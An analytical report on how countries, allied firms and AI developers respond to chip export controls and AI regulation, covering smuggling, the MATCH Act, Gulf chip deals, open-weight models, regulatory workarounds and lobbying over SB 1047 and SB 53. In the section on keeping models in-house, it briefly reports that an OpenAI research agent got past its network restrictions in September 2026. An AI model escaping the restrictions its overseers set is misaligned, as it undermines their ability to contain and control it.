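Some people who think the controls created Huawei's market conclude that the United States should win it back by selling chips to China. The closest thing to a trial of that idea went badly. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies that were eager to buy, but Beijing allowed only a fraction of the sales.

A Chinese company free to buy either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips would also have reason to hesitate over Nvidia's. In a made-up example, using Nvidia's chips for a job saves the company 50 million yuan, but switching to Huawei's later would cost 200 million if Nvidia's supply stopped. The company should then choose Huawei if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 25%. The United States stopped sales of the H20 without warning in 2025, and in November 2026 it restricted computing power that Chinese companies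 had been renting abroad. Each reversal gives buyers less reason to trust the next promise of supply, even if the American government intends to keep it.

Other parts of the response are investments that have already been made. Renewed H200 sales won't lead anyone to close a memory plant, and engineers who have rewritten their programs for Ascend chips have already done the work of switching. Beijing's purchasing rules have also created companies whose profits depend on keeping Nvidia out, and those companies will probably lobby to keep the rules.

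Loosening the chip ban could still have a large effect if Beijing changed its mind. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in a year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would be out of date within a few years. The effect of loosening the equipment controls would last longer, because a lithography machine can print chips for decades, and SMIC would keep every machine it had received even if Washington later regretted the sale.

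## How do third countries and outside firms change the result?

The United States can't decide alone which machines SMIC receives. A Dutch company, ASML, makes most of the world's lithography machines, and Japanese companies make many of the other tools a chip factory needs. When one country imposes a measure, other countries and their firms can join it, sell what that country no longer sells, serve as a route around the measure, demand something in return for their support, or work with others against the country that imposed it. One country can do several of these at once. The Netherlands restricts exports to China, still sells China billions of euros' worth of machines, and is now seeking European allies to oppose an American bill.

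### Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools

Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government withheld the licence for the extreme ultraviolet machine that SMIC had ordered. The American rules of October 2022 covered many more tools but applied mainly to American companies, so Chinese factories could still buy from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. American officials therefore asked both governments for similar rules, and the three reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Netherlands did the same in September for ASML's newer deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are one generation behind extreme ultraviolet, and added some older models a year later.

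The Dutch and Japanese governments each had a reason to wait for the other to act. Japan's Nikon also makes advanced DUV machines, so under a Dutch rule alone, ASML would have lost sales, some of them to Nikon. In the terms used for arms races, the two countries' restrictions were strategic complements, meaning that each country had more reason to impose its own if the other did too.

Joining the export controls cost the companies little at first. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024, and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, came to earn over 40% of its revenue there. Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling tools and building factories for older kinds of chip, and the rules still let them buy many of the tools they wanted. ASML now expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales. Even so, demand for AI chips brought it record third-quarter sales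 of €11.7 billion, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The limits on servicing matter because they would affect machines China already owns, which need maintenance to keep working.

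IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. JPMorgan expects the bill to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to Yeh's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* ("Congress Pushes MATCH Act to Widen Chip Equipment Ban, With the EU's ASML First in Line") (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Huawei's shortages suggest that the existing tool bans have slowed China more than they have helped it.

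People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" and that the EU's trade commissioner also objected. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress while Jetten sought European support. Supporters had hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that it may have to wait.

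The objections were easy to foresee because allies had resisted American controls before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its controls to European companies that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls in November. The Dutch wrote the limits they accepted in 2023 themselves, and they now object to another country writing them. An early sign was that Dutch ministers had already gone to Washington twice in a short period by June 2026 to discuss the bill, as NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports. Companies' quarterly reports are the best place to look for signs that allied companies are filling a gap. ASML's growing Chinese sales were visible in its reports within months.

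It is harder to predict whether the Dutch would refuse. ASML depends on American parts, including light sources that its subsidiary makes in San Diego, so Washington has more power over it than it had over the pipeline companies.

### Diverted chips and rented ones

Chips are much easier to move than lithography machines, and until 2025 most of Southeast Asia could buy them freely. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had made an estimate for 2024, which an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended to 2025.

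| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also estimated the number of sellers in China and how much each one sold, which gave a median of about 700,000.

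The agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method for counting sellers. Two cases also make up about 90% of the alleged diversions, one involving servers from the American company Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Courts have not yet settled most of the allegations. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it is still investigating.

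The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 200,000 of the missing chips reached China. The total smuggled would be 250,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, and 2 million if they had found 10%.

How much of the controls' effect smuggling cancels depends on how many chips China would have had without the controls. Companies sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide from 2022 to 2025, and Epoch's figures imply that China legally imported or made about 1.2 million. If China would otherwise have had 20% of the world total, or 4 million, the controls withheld 2.8 million before smuggling. By Epoch's central estimate, smuggling offset 24% of that, with a range of 10% to 57%. If China would have had only 10% of the world total, the central estimate of the offset is 82%.

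These estimates leave out chips that never enter China. American law restricted selling chips to Chinese companies but not renting chips to them in another country. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents are available for commercial rental. Chinese companies could have rented at most that many, and surely rented far fewer.

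Analysts anticipated both routes, smuggling and remote use. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* warned that smuggling was limited but might grow, and CNAS expected the same in late 2023. On ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, recorded when the Biden administration issued new chip rules in January 2025, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that the rules did not cover remote use. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote use 22 months later, on 16 November 2026, and it takes effect 90 days after the announcement, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the department gave no figure for how much compute Chinese users had been renting.

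Trade statistics gave some early warning but were hard to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was also building many data centres, and buyers were hurrying to order before the new American rules took effect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a more telling comparison. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Even this gap could be partly legitimate, because countries often differ in how they record goods that pass through a third port.

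Counting the chips on site is more direct. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's inspectors found about 86,000. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December that chips often sit in boxes for months before anyone installs them. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after getting the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

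Host countries have also begun to act. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up (Taipei Times, 2025). The United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's trade minister promised tighter rules. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, days after news reports that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia itself. CNAS (2025) found that the enforcement budget of the American bureau responsible for enforcement had fallen in real terms while its duties grew.

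### States that bargained for chips

The Gulf states had more to offer than Malaysia. After Washington extended its chip licensing requirements to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in 2023, the Emirati AI company G42 in effect traded its ties with Huawei for access to American technology. It promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

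In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to replace such bargains with a general rule, the AI Diffusion Framework. It gave 18 close partners almost unrestricted access, kept the ban on China and other rivals, and put most of the world in a middle tier. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each middle-tier country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. Countries and companies could get more by accepting security conditions. The administration wanted the rule to stop diversion and keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries.

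CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the caps might drive countries such as the UAE, India and Malaysia towards a China-led alternative built on open-source software. SemiAnalysis expected the rule to hurt data-centre projects in middle-tier countries but not necessarily to reduce total chip sales, since American companies could build elsewhere.

Nobody found out who was right, because the Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In the same week Trump visited the Gulf and announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to news reports, the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. It had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Deliveries lagged well behind that figure for chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000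 Blackwell chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. But a Blackwell chip is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so even these first approvals exceeded what the basic cap would have allowed each country in three years.

A threat by the Gulf states to buy from Huawei would have been weak, because Huawei can't meet demand even in China. Money and electricity gave them more bargaining power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled the finances of data centres and found that getting power quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A government that can connect a large site within a year or two can therefore offer American companies something they badly want.

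Washington could have predicted this bargaining from the G42 deal, which came nine months before the rule. Other early signs would have been investment pledges from the Gulf and lobbying by American chip and cloud companies. The outcome was harder to predict because it depended on an American election.

### Open-weight models from elsewhere

CSIS's warning has proved more accurate for software than for chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, so a country can use the model without permission from Washington or the developer. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two months later Singapore's national AI programme also used Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages, having built earlier versions on American models. The UAE and Singapore were still buying American chips.

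Some developers outside the US and China also train models from scratch. The UAE's Falcon and the first models from the French company Mistral appeared in 2023, and Swiss universities released Apertus in 2025. None of these was the most capable model of its time. But if a few leading developers withhold a dangerous capability, it stays off the market only until another developer reaches the same level and publishes it. Anthropic points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

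If five developers can build a dangerous model, and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing it within a year, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If one of them promises never to publish, that chance rises only to 0.8⁴, or 41%. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the developer least worried about the danger decides whether the model is published.

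These releases are mostly not reactions to anyone's restraint. Mistral and the Emirati university would probably have published their models whatever American companies did, so the releases belong in the baseline. Withholding a model therefore has a smaller direct effect from the start, which a planner who looked only for hostile reactions would miss.

Withholding a model can still give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. If an open-weight model with the same skill appears a year later, it will find fewer bugs in Firefox than it would have otherwise.

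A company that is behind has good reason to publish its models' weights, since free models attract customers and outside programmers who might otherwise ignore it. The most useful signposts are therefore the gap between the best open and closed models on the same dangerous task, and what developers say about their next release. These can also point towards less openness, as when Anthropic, which sells closed models itself, said in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves.

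### Why partners align or defect

A simple condition describes most of these choices. A partner will join a measure if

b + s + pt > c

where b is what the partner itself gains from the measure's success, s is any side payment, t is the penalty for refusing, p is the chance that the penalty really comes, and c is the cost of joining. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that joining would cost an ally €5 billion and the ally values the security benefit at €1 billion. The sponsor then has to offer more than €4 billion or threaten a penalty. If the ally thinks the threat has a 50% chance of being carried out, the penalty must exceed €8 billion.

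The Dutch joined in 2023 partly because c was small, since ASML could keep selling most of its older machines. The MATCH Act would raise c and rely on t to make up the difference. G42 had little reason of its own to drop Chinese equipment and did so because of s. Malaysia earns money from its data centres and gains little from keeping chips out of China. It tightened its rules when its own supply seemed to be in danger.

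Dependence determines how large t can be. In Epoch's customs data, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Most countries that want advanced chips must buy American designs, so losing access would hurt them. But the United States can't make the chips it restricts without machines from the Dutch firm ASML, so a lasting quarrel with the Netherlands would hurt both countries.

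A partner that has received a side payment may ask for another, and its neighbours will ask for the same. A threat costs nothing if it works, but it gives the partner a reason to reduce its dependence so that the next threat will be weaker. Doubts about p also grow when policy keeps changing. The United States withdrew the diffusion rule two days before it applied, after other governments had prepared for it, and the Dutch may reasonably hope that the MATCH Act will stall.

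Anthropic argues that a commanding American lead in AI would attract partners, while Luttwak's theory predicts that other countries would unite against a leader that grew too strong. The Gulf states moved closer to Washington to get American chips, but the Dutch turned to France and the EU when Washington tried to write their export rules. Both responses make sense if countries want the leader's technology but don't want it to control what they sell. Washington could therefore expect more help from allies if it let them write their own restrictions, though these would probably be looser than it wants, as the Dutch rules of 2023 were.

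## Do AI developers leave or work around strict rules?

Opponents of strict AI rules often predict that developers will leave. Whether leaving helps a developer depends on what the rule covers. If California limited training runs inside the state, a company could avoid the limit by training in Nevada, but it would still have to meet any conditions California set for selling models to Californians.

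A company facing a rule on sales can comply everywhere, keep a separate version for the strict market, or give up that market. A hypothetical developer makes €250 million a year in a strict market, where complying costs €40 million a year. Complying everywhere else too would cost another €30 million, while keeping two versions would cost another €50 million.

| Yearly cost of each choice (€ million) | Comply everywhere | Keep two versions | Leave the market |
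|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 70 | 90 | 250 |
| If keeping two versions costs only 10 | 70 | 50 | 250 |
| If the company makes only 45 in the strict market | 70 | 90 | 45 |

The company complies everywhere in the first case, keeps two versions in the second, and leaves in the third. Moving its head office would save nothing in any of the three cases.

### Pollution havens and the Brussels effect

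Economists have studied a similar prediction, the pollution haven hypothesis, which holds that strict environmental rules push dirty production into countries with lax ones. Early studies found little evidence of this. In 2008, Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor published stronger evidence from American industries between 1977 and 1986. The industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. For the average industry, though, these costs explained only about a tenth of the growth in trade.

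Pollution control is a small part of most industries' costs, and many of the dirtiest industries, such as cement, are expensive to move. Strict rules can cause much more relocation where moving is easy. After the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, recyclers sent many more used car batteries to Mexico, and the economists Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found more underweight births near the Mexican recycling plants. Carbon leakage follows the same pattern, with a low median rate and a few very high ones.

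The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the opposite response the Brussels effect. Companies that want to sell in the EU adopt its rules worldwide because making two versions would cost too much. Apple gave the iPhone a USB-C socket everywhere in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, since a separate European phone would have been inconvenient to make. But software is much easier to vary by region, and when another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it allowed them only in the EU.

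The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had mixed effects too. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide in 2018. Facebook switched the contracts of more than 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, so the law no longer covered them.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would change products abroad and that other governments would copy some of them. The prediction is more plausible for rules about how to train or test a model, because developers usually train one model and sell it everywhere, than for a rule requiring a "you are talking to an AI" label, which a developer can easily show only to Europeans. But rules about training and testing also give developers more reason to keep a model out of Europe.

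### Threats and what followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman complained that the draft EU AI Act would overregulate companies like OpenAI. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply with them, we will cease operations", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It had registered an Irish subsidiary two months before the threat. OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice for AI models, and it was still subject to EU oversight in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

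OpenAI briefly left one country, Italy. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI itself switched off ChatGPT there (The Decoder, 2023). The Garante gave it until 30 April to explain its use of data, give people more rights over their data and establish a legal basis for training on it (*ChatGPT*, 2023). ChatGPT was back on 28 April. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI also made some of the new information available outside Europe, which is a small Brussels effect.

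Italy's Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that under the GDPR, a company with a recognised EU base answers mainly to the regulator in the country where that base is located. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in February 2024, so the court held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator.

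Two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, think other companies could copy this sequence, according to PPC Land. A company could launch from abroad, wait for investigations to begin, then open an office in the country whose regulator it prefers. The scholars doubt that Ireland can judge what OpenAI did before it had an Irish base, while ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the case. OpenAI registered its Irish subsidiary six days before the Italian order, so it probably did not plan the move to escape that order. EU lawmakers could prevent this tactic by letting the authority that opens a case finish it, but a company might then face several national investigations at once.

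Meta withheld a product for much longer. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, in the EU. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the problem was the GDPR, not the AI Act, because regulators had told Meta to pause training on Europeans' posts and were slow to say what it could do. Meta still planned a British release, although British privacy law is nearly identical, which suggests it was reacting more to how regulators handled the law than to how strict it was. By the time it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta was citing uncertainty about the AI Act, The Decoder reported.

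The restriction mostly hurt European developers. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that companies based in the EU may not build on the multimodal Llama models, but companies based elsewhere may build products on them and sell those products in the EU. A French start-up could therefore lose European customers to an American one that uses a model the French company is barred from using.

Meta has since moved back towards Europe. It began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, after the Irish regulator accepted its safeguards. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight multimodal model, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). That licence excludes no region. Meta's Muse agent reached the EU on 7 December, three months after its American launch but only two weeks after its British one (Faisal, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI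 Agent Across the EU*, 2026). If the British launch is the baseline, EU rules account for about two weeks of the three-month delay. They could account for more, because Britain's similar privacy law may also have delayed the launch there.

California's SB 1047 drew similar warnings in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI wrote that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called the warning a "tired argument" and pointed out that the bill would still apply to companies elsewhere that served Californians (Fortune, 2024). In a statement reproduced as Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, he also said that people had predicted an exodus over California's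 privacy law, but it never came.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody found out how developers would have responded to it. A milder law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, moved its headquarters to Texas in 2024, but Musk blamed a California law about schools and gender identity, and he had supported SB 1047. The other companies stayed under SB 53, but this is only weak evidence of how they would have responded to SB 1047, which would have exposed them to lawsuits over the precautions they took.

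### Delaying a release or training elsewhere

A developer can stay in a market with strict rules but release its products there late or with fewer features. Apple brought its AI features to EU iPhones about five months after their American launch, and Meta's chatbot reached the EU in March 2025 with text only. Some delay may be what lawmakers want, if the company uses the time to make the product safer. When a company is only waiting to learn what the law means, regulators could help by answering its questions by a fixed deadline. They would need more staff and would sometimes have to commit to an answer before seeing how people use the product.

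If a country's rules cover only training done within its borders, a developer can avoid them by training elsewhere. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining argument that the finished model was an illegal copy. Stability may have chosen foreign servers for ordinary business reasons, but the result gives other developers a reason to train outside Britain.

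The AI Act is designed to remove this temptation. It requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and its preamble says this applies wherever the model was trained. But European officials then have to check work done on servers they cannot visit. Other governments may also object to the EU regulating their companies' domestic work, much as the Dutch object to the MATCH Act.

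### Staying under a threshold

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. SB 1047's threshold would have been 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of at least $100 million, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

Thresholds like these can change behaviour. French companies take on many extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and economists have found that unusually many have 49. No AI developer is publicly known to have limited a training run to stay under a threshold. The leading companies want the most capable models and pass the thresholds anyway, so companies just behind them have more reason to stay under.

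A developer can also make a model more capable while staying below the compute threshold, for example by distilling a larger model into it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 30 billion parameters, the size of Muse Glimmer, trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a quarter of the EU threshold, however capable the larger model was.

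SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold would have weakened as computing prices fell, even if no developer tried to avoid it. If an H100 chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. That run would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill would cover it, but at $1 it would cost $69 million and fall below the threshold.

Lawmakers can make thresholds harder to avoid by judging what a model can do. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But capability tests are easier to dispute than a count of operations, and a developer may not know until after training whether the rules apply.

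Definitions can also tempt developers to work around a rule. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, so a developer might publish a model's weights to qualify. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that the exemption requires an open licence, with no limits on commercial use or the number of users, and that it does not cover models with systemic risk. A leading developer therefore can't avoid the paperwork by publishing its best model, but a small non-profit that publishes a very capable model has to do the same paperwork as Google.

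### Keeping a model in-house

A law that applies to sales, as the AI Act mostly does, generally does not cover a model that a developer never sells. A company could use a powerful model privately to speed up its own research and release only weaker ones. The law would then leave some of the danger uncovered, since the OpenAI agent that got past its network restrictions in September 2026 was a research model.

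SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Officials would need access to a company's most secret work to check these summaries properly. A rule on internal use also has to apply where the company does its research, which gives the company a reason to move that research elsewhere. A rule on sales does not create this incentive. A government that wants to stop developers from both leaving and working around its rules needs both kinds of rule, and has to keep the burden of the internal-use rule light enough that moving is not worthwhile.

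### Signing part of a code

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to show developers how to comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes no Chinese developers.

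Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. This suggests that xAI objected more to the copyright provisions than to the safety ones, although critics of regulation usually expect the safety provisions to drive developers away.

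A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while Meta has to prove it some other way, as does xAI for the two chapters it rejected. The Commission could have made companies sign all of the code or none of it, but xAI might then have signed none. Under the existing arrangement, a partial signatory still makes safety commitments and has to do extra work on the rest, provided that regulators check its other evidence of compliance.

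The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It has had these powers only since 2 August 2026. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, at a 30% profit margin, would lose profit equal to 6% of its turnover by leaving. That is twice the maximum fine, so even a company determined to break the rules would lose less by staying and paying the fine. The power to restrict a model may therefore deter companies more than the fine does, since it can shut them out of the EU market.

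### How little evidence there is of actual relocation

No leading AI developer appears to have moved its headquarters or main research site to escape an AI safety law. But the laws are new and fairly mild, and the EU has postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later. Developers might still leave if the laws become stricter.

A large company that stays is also easier to notice than a small one that closes or never opens. A study of Google's app store by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that the GDPR led about a third of apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI start-ups. European founders were moving to the United States for money and customers long before the AI Act, so counting those who move now would not show what the Act did.

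Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, the clearest recent case of an AI company relocating. It moved because American limits on investment and chips made it hard to grow as a Chinese company, rather than because of strict AI rules. Manus was small and used other developers' models, so it had little to move. China's commerce ministry still opened a review when Meta agreed to buy the company that December.

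A law that capped or paused training, as Senator Sanders proposes, would give developers a much stronger reason to leave than SB 53 does. A developer can comply with SB 53 by writing reports, but it would have to give up its next model to comply with a cap. To move, it would need a place with enough electricity, staff willing to relocate and hundreds of thousands of chips. Most of those chips are American designs that already need an export licence for many destinations, so the US government could block much of the exit.

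## How do AI developers try to change the rules, and does it work?

A developer that can neither leave a market cheaply nor work around its rules can still try to change the rules. Analysts easily miss this response because most of it happens before anyone has to comply. Suppose a bill would have reduced some risk by 10 units, lobbying turns it into a law that should achieve 4, and evasion cuts that to 3. An evaluator who starts from the law finds that developers' responses offset 25% of the expected reduction. An evaluator who starts from the bill finds 70%, though that overstates the effect of lobbying if the bill had no chance of passing intact.

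### Ways to influence a rule

Companies lobby officials directly. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Campaign contributions are now far larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and to groups that don't have to name their donors.

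Giving technical advice costs much less. Few legislators know what a safety test involves or how much compute next year's models will need, so they ask the companies. Their advice can make a law more workable, and it lets them shape the text. A company can also support a weaker bill to prevent a stronger one.

Preemption means replacing state laws with a federal one, or just blocking them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* points out that the order went against voters in both Republican and Democratic states. An order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

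Many of these campaigns rely on the argument that rules help China. In a 2024 letter against SB 1047, OpenAI said only a "clear federal framework" would preserve the American advantage, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. A year later, OpenAI compared state rules to red tape that might have lost the Space Race. The argument has some force against a rule that stops or delays training, but little against a duty to publish a safety plan, which takes some staff time and would also apply to a Chinese developer selling in California.

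### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early version, in which developers would sign yearly safety certificates under penalty of perjury and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review them. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, spread the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. But as Brookings explained, perjury requires knowingly making a false statement.

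In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. He did so on 15 August. The middle column below is based on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors.

| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees it | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, with an expert board | No new regulator |
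| What developers must do | Give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Take "reasonable care" | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Fines before any harm | Yes | Only if there is an imminent risk | Yes, up to $1 million, mainly for breaking reporting duties |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yes, with binding rules for auditors | No |

Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The best evidence of influence in the bill's history is that Anthropic made a written request and matching amendments followed. But others had asked for some of the same changes, and Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credits "Anthropic and others". Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted. For example, the attorney general could still ask a court to act before any harm had occurred.

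The concessions won over few opponents. Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill six days after the amendments. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems". The bill nevertheless passed the state Senate 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

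Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for how people used the models. He did not adopt two of the industry's main arguments, since he never mentioned China and rejected the view that California should leave the subject to Congress. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign", but Newsom had a reason to protect the industry even without lobbying. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

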